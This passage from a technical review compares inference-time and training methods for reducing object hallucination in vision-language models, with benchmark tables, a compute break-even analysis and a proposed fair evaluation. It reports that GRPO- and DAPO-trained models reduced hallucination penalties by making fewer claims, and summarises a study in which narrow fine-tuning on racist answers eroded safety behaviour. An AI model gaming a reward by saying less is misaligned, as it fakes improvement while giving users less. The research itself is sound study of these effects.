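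The next table gives results on the adversarial questions. The last two columns were calculated from accuracy and F1, assuming 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones. The names after DPO and DCD are the preference datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Present objects recognised | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 83.5% | 76% | about 137 |
| VCD | 80.9% | 83% | about 323 |
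| DPO, RLHF-V | 77.8% | 58% | about 40 |
| DPO, BPO | 82.7% | 75% | about 149 |
| DPO, RLAIF-V | 82.2% | 77% | about 183 |
| DPO, VLFeedback | 73.6% | 48% | about 14 |
| DCD, BPO | 83.7% | 79% | about 169 |

DPO on VLFeedback had the opposite effect to VCD. It nearly eliminated false claims that an object was present, but also made the model miss more than half of the objects that were there. Fine-tuning can therefore cause a general shift towards one answer, similar to the one critics found in contrastive decoding, so papers on trained methods need the same constant-shift control.

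VCD's scores here are almost identical to those in Huang and colleagues' table, so both groups probably took them from an earlier paper that used sampling. If so, the comparison would exaggerate VCD's disadvantage, although Yin and colleagues also found a drop when they used greedy decoding throughout.

DCD hardly changed accuracy on the adversarial questions with any of the four datasets, but on the random questions it raised accuracy from 86.7% to as much as 88.8%. Chen and colleagues also tried using a different picture as the negative input, which requires no training. On one set of POPE questions, this scored 86.13%, against 86.25% with the trained projector, a difference of about four questions out of 3,000. (They label the set adversarial, but its baseline matches the one for their popular questions.) The trained projector had a clearer advantage on MM-Vet's open-ended questions, scoring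 29.4 against 25.1. DCD still runs the model twice for every answer, so it lacks one of the main benefits of training.

### Fewer errors or fewer details

A model can lower its hallucination rate by mentioning fewer objects. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, measure this trade-off with a score that combines CHAIR-I, written as $h$, with the share of the picture's objects that the caption covers, $c$:

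$$\text{Caption Score} = \frac{2(1-h)c}{(1-h)+c}$$

If a picture contains five objects, the caption "There is a table" can have a perfect CHAIR score, but its coverage is 20% and its Caption Score is 33%.

Both kinds of method were tested on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column of the table shows results from checking captions against a longer list of 160 objects. "Off-policy" means training on a fixed set of answers, and "on-policy" means training on answers the model generates during training.

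| Method | Kind | AMBER | COCO | COCO, longer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| VCD | Inference-time | 76.5 | 72.7 | 65.9 |
| OPERA | Inference-time | 76.3 | 73.7 | 65.3 |
| VTI | Inference-time | 47.7 | 50.2 | 33.6 |
| DPO | Off-policy | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| mDPO | Off-policy | 76.3 | 74.2 | 66.5 |
| OPA-DPO | Off-policy | 67.8 | 72.2 | 53.9 |
| GRPO | On-policy | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
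| DAPO | On-policy | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO | On-policy | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

VTI did very badly, which fits the damage Wu and colleagues found on the same model. A lower strength might have worked better. Most of the trained methods also failed to improve much on the unmodified model, and several made it worse.

GRPO and DAPO are reinforcement-learning methods in which the model writes several captions for a picture and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Every word in a caption shares one score, so a caption with six real objects and one invented one may lose credit for all seven. The model can avoid this penalty by making fewer claims. In detailed captions, the average number of separate facts fell from 41.6 to 31.7 with GRPO and to 24.3 with DAPO.

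Long and colleagues designed SCAPO to prevent this. It divides each caption into short parts and scores them separately. If the model writes "A table stands by the window, with a chair beside it" but there is no chair, SCAPO rewards the part about the table and penalizes the part about the chair. It also slightly penalizes parts that mention no listed objects, which discourages vague filler.

This scoring requires labels for which objects are absent as well as which are present. Long and colleagues therefore had another model label all 160 objects in 5,000 pictures. They checked samples by hand and refined the instructions until they found no errors in a new sample of 30 pictures per object.

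SCAPO's gain comes mostly from added detail. On AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of mentioned objects that were invented barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. On COCO, coverage rose from 64.3% to 73.7% and the invented share fell from 15.1% to 13.4%. The longer list used for COCO also supplied the training rewards, which favours SCAPO, so the AMBER result is better evidence of a general improvement.

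INFUSE reduced hallucinations more than VGA did. On Qwen3-VL-8B, INFUSE lowered the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination from 26.5% to 13.0%, while coverage rose from 62.3% to 67.4%. On Qwen2.5-VL, VGA lowered the share by less than two percentage points, and coverage fell. The methods were tested on different models, but the models' starting scores were similar.

The source of INFUSE's improvement is uncertain. On LLaVA-1.5, the first stage alone lowered the share of invented objects on AMBER from 7.8% to 7.3%, and both stages together lowered it to 4.2%. The second stage includes ordinary training on 2,000 human-corrected answers, which may account for much of the gain. The reported ablations don't include a model with only that training.

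Coverage fell on another captioning test, where LLaVA-1.6 mentioned 51.1% of the objects with INFUSE and 55.0% without it, even though its answers were equally long. The scores on MMHal, a set of open-ended questions graded by GPT-4, deserve little weight. Sarker and colleagues report an overall score of 3.78 for LLaVA-1.5 with INFUSE, but its eight category scores average 3.10. The two numbers should be equal if the categories are the same size, as they are in Huang and colleagues' results on the same benchmark.

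APASI lowered CHAIR-S from 44.4% to 23.8% on Qwen2-VL-7B and from 38.1% to 28.8% on LLaVA-1.6. These are large reductions for newer models, but Lu and colleagues don't report coverage for them, so part of the gain could come from less complete descriptions.

### When training pays for itself

If training takes $H$ GPU-hours and an intervention adds $t$ seconds of GPU time to every answer, the two cost the same after

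$$N = \frac{3600\,H}{t}$$

answers. Ten GPU-hours equal 36,000 seconds. ONLY added about 0.23 seconds per caption in its designers' test, which gives about 157,000 captions. VCD added about 3.5 seconds in the same test, which gives about 10,300.

INFUSE took 6.2 GPU-hours (3.1 hours on two H100s). One round of APASI on 23,000 examples took about 69 GPU-hours (520 minutes on eight older V100s), including the time to make the preference pairs. The table gives the number of captions after which training takes less GPU time overall.

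| Training | Against ONLY (0.23 s) | Against VCD (3.5 s) | Against SHIELD (4.75 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFUSE | 97,000 | 6,400 | 4,700 |
| APASI, one round | 1,090,000 | 71,000 | 53,000 |

A busy service could reach most of these break-even points within days, while a researcher with a few thousand images might never reach them. Nullu and PTI add almost no running time, so training has no realistic break-even point against them and is worthwhile only if it gives better results.

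The calculation assumes that an hour costs the same on every GPU. If an hour on an H100 costs three times as much as an hour on the card that serves users, all the figures for INFUSE triple. The calculation also assumes that the server handles one request at a time. If the server could process 20 captions together in about the time it takes to process one, VCD would add only 0.18 seconds of GPU time per caption, and INFUSE would need about 128,000 captions to break even.

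The reported figures also omit the computing time spent choosing settings, which can exceed that of the final training run. Sarker and colleagues report nine combinations of settings for INFUSE. If training with each took as long as the final run, the total would be about 56 GPU-hours. Training-free methods have the same problem. Generating 500 captions for each of Huang and colleagues' 15 SHIELD settings, at 7.34 seconds per caption, would take about 15 hours on one GPU. That is more GPU-hours than INFUSE's final run, though on a slower card.

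Finally, GPU time doesn't measure human work. INFUSE relies on answers that people corrected for the RLHF-V dataset. That data already exists, but a developer working on medical scans, for example, might have to pay for new corrections.

### What training can damage

Chen and colleagues found that DPO weakened LLaVA-1.5's general abilities. On SEED-Bench, a broad multiple-choice test of image understanding, accuracy fell from 58.6% to between 54.5% and 57.4%, depending on the preference dataset. DCD kept it at 58.6%.

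They attribute this to likelihood displacement. DPO rewards only the gap between the log-probabilities of two answers, so training can widen the gap while making both answers less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the better answer by 2 and that of the worse one by 5. The gap grows by 3, just as it would if the better answer had gained 3 and the worse one had stayed the same. The lost probability must go to other answers, which may be worse than either. In one example, a model trained with DPO generated questions to itself and switched into Japanese.

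Fine-tuning doesn't always cause this damage. With APASI, LLaVA-1.5's score on MMBench, another broad test, rose from 62.3 to 66.7 after one round. INFUSE slightly improved its scores on two standard question-answering tests. Training-free methods can also have side effects. VCD lowered accuracy on SEED-Bench to 57.0%, and SHIELD lowered LLaVA-1.5's MME scores for calculation from 72.5 to 57.5 and for translation from 95.5 to 82.5. However, a developer can switch off VCD or SHIELD for a calculation, but can undo fine-tuning only if they have stored the old weights.

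Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B with LoRA on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. They asked the model ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. A second model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100, and they counted only the worst of three answers to each question. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7. It was 41.2 on questions without pictures, so a text-only safety test would have underestimated the damage.

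Gulati and Raval still report a score of 39.1 when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. They give the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, in which all the examples were harmful but the LoRA adapters were much smaller. One of the two figures may be a copying error, so the effect of small amounts of harmful data is less certain than it looks.

The experiment shows that narrow training can change behaviour far outside its subject. Its training data was deliberately harmful, so it doesn't show that training against hallucination makes a model unsafe, but a large, automatically collected preference dataset might contain harmful answers that nobody noticed. The benchmarks for APASI, INFUSE and DCD measure hallucination and general ability, so they would probably not detect such a change in behaviour.

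Gulati and Raval also tried to repair the model. Further fine-tuning on harmless answers reduced the problem more than steering the hidden states did, but neither removed it completely.

One advantage of training over a fixed rule, such as PAI or a steering vector, is that it can adjust millions of weights and learn a different response to each kind of picture. SCAPO and INFUSE each increased coverage on AMBER without increasing errors, as a learned correction should be able to do. But the failures of GRPO and DAPO show that a model can also learn a crude rule, such as saying less.

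### Using both together

Having the model describe the picture before it answers is a training-free change that seems to work well alongside training. Long and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER's yes/no questions. Adding the description raised accuracy from 83.9% to 86.9% without training, and accuracy reached 87.4% when the SCAPO-trained model wrote the description and answered. The description therefore accounts for 3.0 of the 3.5 points gained. The paper's main results include this step for SCAPO but not for the unmodified model, which makes the training look more useful for yes/no questions than it was.

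Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern on POPE. Training on 130,000 examples improved LLaVA-1.5's captions but lowered its F1 from 85.9 to 85.0 when it answered directly. When prompted to describe the picture first, the trained model scored 87.4, compared with 86.9 for the unmodified model.

The extra step is slow because the model has to write a whole caption before giving a one-word answer. It also doesn't always help. VDGD, for example, lost accuracy on POPE.

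It would be more useful to know whether an attention edit or a steering vector still helps after good preference training. The gains may overlap, since the intervention and the training would correct many of the same errors. A developer would have to recompute any steering vectors, because training changes the hidden states. Fine-tuning can also make an intervention less effective. For example, TTC worked less well against adversarial images on fine-tuned CLIP encoders than on the original one.

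### A fair comparison

A fair test would take one current model, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, and compare its performance unmodified, with the best training-free methods, with the best preference training, and with both. Every run would use greedy decoding, the same prompt and the same images.

The test should also compare captions with the same amount of detail. A length limit doesn't ensure this, because one model may stop well before it. Experimenters could adjust the strength of each method until the captions cover the same share of the picture's objects, then compare the number of invented objects. If a method can't reach that coverage at any strength, that is also a useful result.

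Each method should get the same tuning budget, on pictures that aren't in the final test. The trained methods need a control with only ordinary fine-tuning on the same correct answers, to show whether a more elaborate objective such as INFUSE's adds anything. For yes/no questions, both trained and training-free methods need the constant-shift control, with the constant chosen on separate questions.

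The usual 500 pictures are too few to reliably detect the small gains on newer models. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in CHAIR-S from about 25% to 22%, a test would need roughly 3,300 pictures per method if each method captioned different pictures, and fewer if they all captioned the same ones. Training results also vary from run to run, so the experimenters should train each model with several random seeds and repeat the calibration of each steering method with different examples.
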